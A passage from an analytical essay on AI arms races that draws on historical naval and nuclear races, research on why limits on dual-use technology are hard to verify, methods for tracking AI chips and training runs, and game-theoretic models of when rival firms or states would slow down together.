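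That last step is doubtful. When a firm pollutes a river, most of the harm falls on other people, but extinction would kill the winner too, and sharing the risk does not reduce the winner's own. Racing despite a high risk makes sense only for a government that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction, which is what full enmity means in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The Lowy Institute's argument also changes the conclusion, because if the winner's lead were permanent, the race would be more intense than other races but would end.

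### Races that ended, paused or moved

Huntington's thirteen arms races run from 1840 to the Soviet-American nuclear race, which was under way when he wrote. He thought a race could end in war, in a formal or informal agreement, or in victory for one side when the other gives up. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, and its editors added a table of how each race ended. Five ended in war, after about 5 years on average. Three ended in arms control, after about 10 years, and four petered out after an average of 20. (The editors' note counts five in the last group, but their table lists only four.)

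These averages fit Huntington's view that the danger of war is greatest near the start of an arms race. A state that sees its superiority slipping away may attack while it is still ahead. If it does nothing and then tries desperately to catch up, the challenger may fight to keep its gains. Once both sides settle into regular increases, each comes to expect them, and a peaceful ending becomes more likely. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because four of the five wars in the table are the same one, the Second World War.

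Of the races in the table that ended, the longest was between Britain and France, from 1840 to 1866. For about a century France had kept its navy at roughly two-thirds of Britain's strength, and then it tried to draw level. In 1850 it launched a steam battleship better than any the British had, and Britain took two years to match it. France launched its first ironclad (a warship with iron armour) in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain did. By May 1861 it had 15 ironclads built or under construction to Britain's 7. But Britain had more industry and was determined to use it, and by 1866 it led by 19 to 13. France gave up, and the rivalry paused for about twenty years. Both navies' budgets stayed steady until 1884, when Britain began a new naval race against France and Russia together.

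Argentina and Chile came closer to ending their naval race. In 1902, after twelve years, they settled the border dispute that was its main cause and limited their navies in the same agreement. But competition then moved to a new rival and a new kind of ship. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts, the largest battleships of the time, and within a decade of the agreement Argentina and Chile were ordering them too.

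Germany began its naval race with Britain in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet large enough that Britain could not fight it without becoming vulnerable to France and Russia. Instead, the German fleet pushed Britain closer to both. The race slackened in 1912. The two governments had failed to reach a formal agreement, but relations improved, and Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. Germany then shifted its effort from the navy back to building up its army against France, and the two countries were at war two years later. Huntington thought states could seldom afford two arms races at once, so when one slowed, they could spend the money on another.

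The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a battleship race among the United States, Britain and Japan. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the Americans and the British competed over those until they signed another treaty in London in 1930. More dangerous enemies appeared soon afterwards, and the naval rivalry between the two countries ended for good. Japan had agreed to a smaller fleet than theirs, but in 1934 its new leaders refused to accept this any longer, and the race that followed ended in war with the attack on Pearl Harbor. Huntington blamed the change in what Japan's leaders wanted, rather than the inequality itself.

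The nuclear arms race slowed a great deal, and part of it moved to other weapons, but it did not end. American and Soviet leaders signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. The agreement capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. Large reductions came only as the Cold War ended. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 by 2025. New START, the last remaining treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Russia had also been developing weapons outside the treaty's limits, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

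Biological weapons are the clearest case of one side exploiting the other's restraint. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned them but included no system of inspection. The Soviet Union had helped to write the ban but secretly enlarged its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

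The Soviet Union seems to have gained nothing by cheating. The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, yet it was no easier to attack, because it still had nuclear weapons. The persistence argument predicts that a country will be harmed if it stops racing while its rival continues, but the United States was not. A country with no other deterrent might have fared worse.

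Arms control agreements like these are rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal secrets that would help an attacker. Most of the endings above did not depend on inspections. Britain and the United States stopped competing when they had worse enemies, and Argentina and Chile stopped after settling their border. In both cases the rivals had less reason to fear each other.

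The two sides can both cite these cases because each means something different by a race ending. Several pairs of rivals have stopped racing, but the technology usually keeps improving because someone else still has a reason to improve it. Britain and the United States never raced each other again after 1930, but both built far better warships over the next fifteen years to use against Germany and Japan. Huntington studied pairs of states, while Schmookler and Dafoe make claims about the whole system of states, so a long list of pairs that stopped racing does not refute Schmookler and Dafoe.

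### Races in quantity and in quality

Huntington also distinguished races in which states add more of the same weapons from those in which they replace old weapons with better ones. Before 1914, France and Germany competed mainly in the number of soldiers, and when one added troops, the other added a comparable number. The Anglo-French naval race became a contest of quality when steam and iron made older ships obsolete.

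Huntington thought races in quantity were more likely than races in quality to lead to war, because the richer or more determined side gradually pulls ahead while the cost to both keeps rising. In a race in quality, each new weapon brings the two sides back towards equality. France, for example, could never have matched Britain's wooden fleet, but it started level once only ironclads counted. Huntington even suggested that a race in quality might be a desirable form of competition between the superpowers, at least compared with limited wars. He was writing before intercontinental missiles cut the time for decisions to minutes, and the editors of the 1987 reprint objected that a war nobody wanted could now start by accident.

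If he was right, the feature that makes these races less likely to end in war also makes them harder to finish. Each new weapon gives the losing side another chance, so it has less reason to give up. AI competition is mostly of this type, because a better model can make its predecessors obsolete within months. But firms and governments also compete heavily on the quantity of chips and data centres, where the richer side can pull ahead. An advantage in quantity is harder to copy than a method and could last longer.

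### Ending a race by winning it

One argument for racing is that, because the pressure to compete persists, the better side should win early. If a worse race is coming anyway, it may be safer to have it now, while the technology is weaker and only a few countries can compete. A small group can also reach an agreement more easily than a large one. On this view, the United States might have used its lead after 1945 to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and so prevented the buildup of arsenals that followed. A leading country might not need to build many weapons if it could convince its rivals that they would never catch up.

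The atomic bomb is a discouraging example. The United States was the only country that had it from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but found no way to keep its monopoly that it was willing to use. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once. This might in theory have preserved American supremacy, but the government was never going to do it. Meanwhile, the American success had given every other power a reason to want the bomb. A display of strength deters rivals only if they believe the lead will last. Otherwise it spurs them to catch up, as when the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 led the United States to spend far more on space.

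Gwern puts the same problem to those who want the United States to reach AGI first. If it does so at most a year or two before China, China's leaders will then know that AGI is possible, have some idea of how to build it, and have strong reasons to hurry. The United States could try to sabotage the Chinese programme by hacking, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, share the technology to appease China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern asks those who favour racing which of these they would choose and why they think a government would do it instead of settling for something easier, and does not accept asking the AGI for a better idea as a plan.

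In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead to make its systems safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan would work only if China refrained from attacking before the United States finished, the United States could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable consequences, and its government cared about safety after winning. Even then, a monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

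Military superiority might also be less useful than Aschenbrenner assumed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the same paper cites, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of the AI race would still have a working nuclear deterrent, and the winner could not dictate terms.

The victories on Huntington's list were more modest than the one Aschenbrenner had in mind. Britain beat France in 1866 by showing that it would outbuild any French challenge, and it had to keep paying for a larger fleet afterwards. Huntington expected a state to accept defeat only if defeat did not damage its vital interests. France could tolerate having a navy two-thirds the size of Britain's. A government that expects to lose its independence if it is defeated in AI has no such reason to give up.

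### How long AI leads last

Leads in AI have so far been short. GPT-4 held first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from its launch in May 2023 until March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. In late 2025 Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A few months later it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

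By these measures, the winner's lead would be shorter than the year or two Gwern supposed. A country seven months ahead that paused for six months of safety work would have one month left to negotiate. France led in ironclads for several years and still did not win the race.

The averages cover only released models, so a firm that kept its best system to itself would have a longer lead than outsiders could measure. Systems with similar test scores can also differ in reliability, and one side may have enough chips to run more copies than the other. If AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, a seven-month lead might grow into the permanent one that the Lowy Institute's article describes. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

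The record so far supports the premise that no lead lasts, but it comes from a period in which people still did most of the research. It is therefore a better guide to competition among firms selling similar products than to the scenario governments fear most. A government that raced for a permanent lead would be assuming that such a lead is possible, which none of these figures has yet shown. If it was wrong, its rival would be a few months behind and in more of a hurry than before.

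## Why limits on dual-use technology are hard to check

Rivals that fear each other will seldom agree to slow down unless each can check that the other has done so. Each side therefore has to reveal enough for the other to detect cheating without revealing its own weaknesses, which is hard for some technologies.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difficulty to distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily military use can be told apart from civilian use, and an agreement needs more inspection when this is harder to do. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections reveal more sensitive information when that use is more widespread.

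### Detection and disclosure

Military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart if they look different, if people build and deploy them differently, and if converting one into the other takes a long time. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, and disguising it as a merchant ship would make it worse at fighting. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors can learn little about its purpose from a satellite photograph and have to go inside.

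How much an inspector learns depends on how integrated the technology is. An inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones could also see how the country builds its other military drones, how many more it could build in a war, and which designs give its firms an edge. An inspector at a nuclear plant would learn much less about the country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal the secrets of their nuclear industry, but they mentioned no risk to other military secrets. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

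The table places one of Vaynman and Volpe's cases in each of the four possible combinations.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: treaties that each side checked with its own intelligence | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970: repeated talks but no treaty |

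Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be easiest for technologies like long-range missiles. They call the combination at the bottom right a "dead zone" because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. In the two mixed cases, states face only one of the problems and can often work around it. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors because spies and observers could recognise a warship under construction. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors but restricted when and where they could go.

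### A missile silo and a fermenter

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s both countries kept many of their missiles in hardened underground silos at isolated sites. Space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads surrounded by support buildings. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe argue that analysts could do this mainly because the rockets and their launch sites had changed, since the 1971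 intelligence estimate refers to those differences rather than to better satellites.

A fermenter is a tank in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. It could be making beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon, and you could not tell which from a photograph. Even a visit might not be enough, because the operator could empty and clean the tank before the inspectors arrived. They would need samples, production records and the right to come at short notice, but the samples and records could expose a drug company's most valuable strains and methods. Inspectors can check a missile silo without learning much about the rest of the economy, but checking fermenters would take them into businesses throughout the food and drug industries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years, has no inspection system.

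### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, in the modern era. They counted 24 technologies and divided those whose properties had changed over time into separate episodes, for a total of 29. For each episode, they rated distinguishability and integration as high or low. They used treaties, negotiating records and declassified intelligence to find out whether states had reached an agreement and what obstacles they had faced. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

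Several of the 23 cases are weak tests of the theory. Nuclear technology and early long-range rockets both count as strong support, though only nuclear technology produced a treaty, because the theory describes their shared problem as severe but "often surmountable", a description that fits either outcome. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone, although the authors' summary records no attempt to negotiate a limit on them. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical ratings, but the authors put only biological weapons in the dead zone. They class chemical weapons as a niche technology because armed forces have few uses for them, which is equally true of biological weapons. This classification matches the outcome, since chemical weapons have an intrusive inspection system, but the ratings alone would not have predicted that outcome.

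Technologies that changed over time are better evidence. Satellites, in contrast to rockets, became harder to sort into harmless and dangerous. In the 1960s American analysts could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information revealed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

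### Whether politics matters more

Many scholars think politics decides most arms control. On this view, governments sign treaties when relations are good or when neither side is ahead, and blame problems with verification when they don't want to sign. The anti-satellite talks took place as relations between the superpowers were collapsing, which could explain their failure without reference to the technology.

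In reply, Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and argue only that, "all else being equal," some technologies make agreement harder. They also point out that the anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June of that year. In 1987 the two governments agreed to highly intrusive inspections of shorter-range missiles, but still could not agree on anti-satellite weapons.

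This comparison is the best evidence for the theory, because the governments were the same and only the technology differed. It is imperfect because Reagan wanted missile defences that a ban might have hampered, so his administration had a motive to stress how hard a ban would be to check.

The theory holds all else equal, so it also doesn't measure how much technology matters compared with other factors. Japan abandoned the naval treaties when its leaders no longer wanted them, even though the treaties were easy to check. The theory is more useful for predicting what willing governments can agree on than for predicting whether they will be willing. But the two are connected, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can verify it.

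### What can be told apart in AI, and what can be counted

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because any sign of a system's purpose will probably be hidden in its code, and opening one system to inspectors could expose many others. They therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail. This prediction extrapolates from their data, which leave out technologies, such as electricity, that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves. AI is largely such a technology.

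Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, made an early attempt to apply the theory in more detail in *The GPT Dilemma*. The dilemma is that general AI models strengthen a country's economy and its armed forces at the same time, so states will adopt them everywhere and their rivals will have to guess why. Hickey added that how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart can differ from one stage of development to the next. States cooperate in tracking nuclear material, for example, while competing over nuclear weapons. He thought computing power was the most promising place to look for such a distinction among the main inputs to AI, which also include data and algorithms.

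Much of the later research on computing power tries to avoid having to distinguish civilian from military uses. If a treaty limits all AI training above a certain size, inspectors can measure the computing power used without asking what it is for, which makes cheating easier to define. But the limit then restricts civilian work too, and inspectors need access to commercial sites as well as military ones.

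| Layer | Can outsiders tell military from civilian? | Can they count it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | No | Mostly, because few firms make them |
| **Data centres** | Seldom | Large ones, unless someone hides them well |
| **Training runs** | Only by examining data and code | In principle, on chips that inspectors monitor |
| **Model weights** | No | No, because they are easy to copy |
| **Uses** | Sometimes, as when a model steers a missile | Only those with visible effects |

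### Chips and data centres

One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the processors' finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre is technically feasible. The paper sets aside legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

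Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified data centres holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

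Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal who is using it. Chinese firms can rent American chips in other countries, and in November 2026 the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve these firms to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had been investigating one Singapore-based provider, Megaspeed, since 2024 for possible export control violations.

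Inspectors can visit a site to count its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this established method as invasive. It rates a newer method, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server whose location is known, as not invasive. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would locate only chips whose owners let them reply.

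Finding secret data centres is the weakest part of the system. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four smaller ones. If a government is actively hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

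Whether a site of that size matters depends on the limit. Four of the proposals they compare would ban training runs above a certain size, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated maximum, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. A strict limit is therefore much harder to check than a loose one. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a limit has to fall over time to give the same protection.

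### Training runs

Suppose a country declares that one of its data centres spent March training a weather model. Inspectors could ask for regular snapshots of the model and a record of its training data, pick some segments of the run at random, and repeat them on computers that both sides have secured. If 5 percent of the segments were false and repeating a false segment always exposed it, checking 60 segments would catch at least one false one about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors could then use power meters to help check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing done there.

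*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six sources of evidence that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could interview staff and set up whistleblower programmes sooner than they could deploy new devices, but nobody knows how well this would work against a government whose staff are loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

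Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for checking limits on AI by how close they are to use. States can already inspect sites, read cloud companies' billing records and monitor power use. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need more engineering but no new science. Meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did still need research, although a treaty would need them most. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years before enough chips have them. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make production harder to track.

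Software can already recognise AI training from a computer's power and memory use, and was right 95 percent of the time in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. But this does not show whether the model being trained is military or civilian. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users could disguise forbidden work as permitted work. A treaty could instead limit training on weapons data, and inspectors could look for such data. But Baker and colleagues note that small models, which these methods do not cover, may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

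Some of this research could weaken Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI, because their theory deliberately holds monitoring methods constant. If a sealed device could examine a training run and report only whether the run broke the rules, inspection would reveal much less, even if a country used AI widely. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make this possible.

Both sides would have to trust the device, however. The inspectors would fear that the host had tampered with it, and the host would fear that it secretly sent data back to them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's traffic for later checking, but offers only a schematic design. Ansari thinks it is enough for a break-in to such equipment to leave traces, the standard nuclear inspectors apply. Even a perfect device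 would check only the data centres where it was installed.

### Model weights and uses

A finished model's weights are a file that can be copied, so there may be many more copies than the known ones. Inspectors also can't tell from the weights whether the model is military. Hickey gives the example of a model that helps doctors make diagnoses and could also help an army decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can run them, but this would have to begin before anyone made an unprotected copy. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden site might be enough to run it.

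For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess. Other states can sometimes see a forbidden act without inspections, as when a missile destroys a satellite, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

Limits are harder to check when the forbidden act is a decision. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). From outside, an air strike approved by an officer can look exactly like one ordered by a machine. Checking would require examining command systems and their records, which a military would be especially reluctant to show a rival.

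## When self-interested rivals would slow down together

Rivals may keep to a limit that nobody can fully check if each would rather keep it than break it. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). If they meant it, their firms are in something like a stag hunt, and the main obstacle to a pause is mistrust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when firms that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them.

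### A model of racing and pacing

The model has two firms. Each can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and can change its speed at any time. Safety research and public institutions also advance, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes this threshold, after which both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

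A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. Racing means developing at speed 1 regardless of the state of safety, and pacing means developing at speed g, along the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger as a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 59 percent. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety, they convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

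Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that a firm that slows down advances at half speed. A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α = 1.0 in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β = 0.5 because its rival is also advancing more slowly, so each firm's net loss is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. These two losses are the model's cutoffs, because slowing down is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up.

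| Effective hazard | With g = 0.5 | With g = 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Permanent pacing fails |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 | Universal racing fails, and pacing is an equilibrium |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma. Each earns more when both race than when both pace, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The public might want them to slow down, but these firms ignore harm to anyone else.

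Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on whether the firms can react to each other. The next table gives one firm's total discounted profit per unit of its starting profit rate. Both firms start level at the threshold, the hazard is a constant 0.9, and the discount rate is r = 3. Each firm picks one policy and never changes it.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
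| **Firm races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 0.400 they get if both pace to the 0.345 they get if both race. But suppose each firm watches the other, paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up then gets 0.345 rather than 0.417, so it does better to keep pacing. The ability to see and respond to each other turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

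A firm still can't bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 in which a leader at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader races too, it earns 0.3448. If it paces until the rival catches up and then races, it gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and earns 0.3396. So it races, although racing earns it only 1.5 percent more. If the rival were going to pace after catching up, the leader would slow down, because it would then earn 0.3699 by doing so.

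Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This applies only to a leader, because the risk depends on the more capable firm. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

The faster safety research is, the less firms give up by slowing down. At a constant hazard of 0.3, the firms race if g is 0.5, because the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but slow down if g is 0.9, because it is then above the upper cutoff. Even if safety research can keep up with almost the fastest possible development, the firms may still race, because there is always some range of hazards in which they could either race or slow down. The model treats g as fixed, but real AI firms do much of the safety research themselves. A firm that slowed down could give more staff and chips to safety, which would raise g, but it would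 also have fewer advanced models to study.

The firms also have to start close enough to the threshold. If both are already above it, pausing gives up growth while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5, racing is the better choice under the formulas if safety would need more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. A firm that thinks AI is already far ahead of safety may decide it is too late to slow down, even though it takes the danger seriously.

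Cooperation between firms is not necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing past the threshold than by pacing. Two firms that trusted each other might agree to do this, which would put the public at risk.

Real people may not follow such strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated their race game, letting strategies that earned more spread through a population. When payoffs strongly influenced which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then respond to the rival's last move, and at 90 percent it was to start Safe and then respond. This fits the prediction that greater danger favours conditional restraint. However, the simulation matched the human players best when payoffs had little influence,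 so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to greater danger.

### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. In practice, AI firms often have more capable models in the laboratory than on the market, and their rivals see only the released models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. During the lag a firm can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival then races as fast as it can.

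With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and a constant hazard of λ, cheating pays

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)) / (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) / (2 + λ).

The first term is what the cheating firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once both are racing. A firm that keeps pacing earns 0.4, so pacing lasts only if B(L) is at most 0.4. At a hazard of 0.75, B(L) equals 0.4 when L is about 0.27.

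| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **0.5 or less** | None |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.75** | 0.27 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1.0 or more** | Any |

As the technology gets more dangerous, a secret lead is worth less and pacing can withstand a longer lag. The time units are arbitrary. A firm with r = 3 values profit one unit from now at 5 percent of the same profit today. If a real firm discounted its profits at 30 percent a year, one unit would be ten years and a lag of 0.27 units would be almost three years. But changing the length of a unit also changes the growth rates and the hazard, and nobody has measured those for AI, so the table can't show how many months of secrecy would be safe.

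Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal progress before they release it. For example, they could let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside their laboratories. This would make pacing possible at lower hazards but would not guarantee it, because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The results differ because, in their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot react to its rivals afterwards. A team that learns it is only slightly behind can work out how much safety to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that learns its rival has sped up can speed up too. The rival expects this response, so it has less reason to speed up.

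The kind of knowledge also differs. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether a team knows how capable its rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh ask how soon a firm learns that its rival has stopped holding back. Publishing test scores just before both sides make a decision they can't reverse could raise the risk, while continuously monitoring their development could lower it.

Faster detection can do harm when the firms doubt each other's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may never be willing to stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The hazard is ten times the discount rate, so even this small chance is worth a lot.

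In this example, both firms can stop at an agreed date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, because waiting to confirm that the other had stopped would leave a firm in danger for too long. With faster news, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Once the news takes less than about 0.56 units on average, a firm can stop first without losing too much, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Partial transparency is therefore worse here than either very slow or very fast detection.

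Inspections that took months to report might therefore weaken an agreement to stop on a fixed date. But this problem arises only at moderate levels of trust. If firms trust each other enough, faster news helps them, and if they have almost no trust, realistic improvements in detection make little difference.

### Four situations for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, models when two states would pause rather than race to superintelligence. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. Pausing makes a state less likely to win but removes this risk if it does.

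The result depends on four quantities. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The third, C, is how bad a catastrophe from lost control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. The fourth is uncertainty, σ, which is how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

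Suppose two equally capable states face a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe victory, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. In 85 percent of those victories it gets 1, and in the other 15 percent it loses C, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.59. If C is lower, each state would race even if it knew its rival would pause.

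A state whose rival is already racing needs a much stronger reason to pause, because it would give up most of its chance of winning without making its rival any safer. With the same numbers, it pauses only if C is above 8.86. The table gives both limits for equally capable states under the preprint's three sets of assumptions.

| | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
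|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

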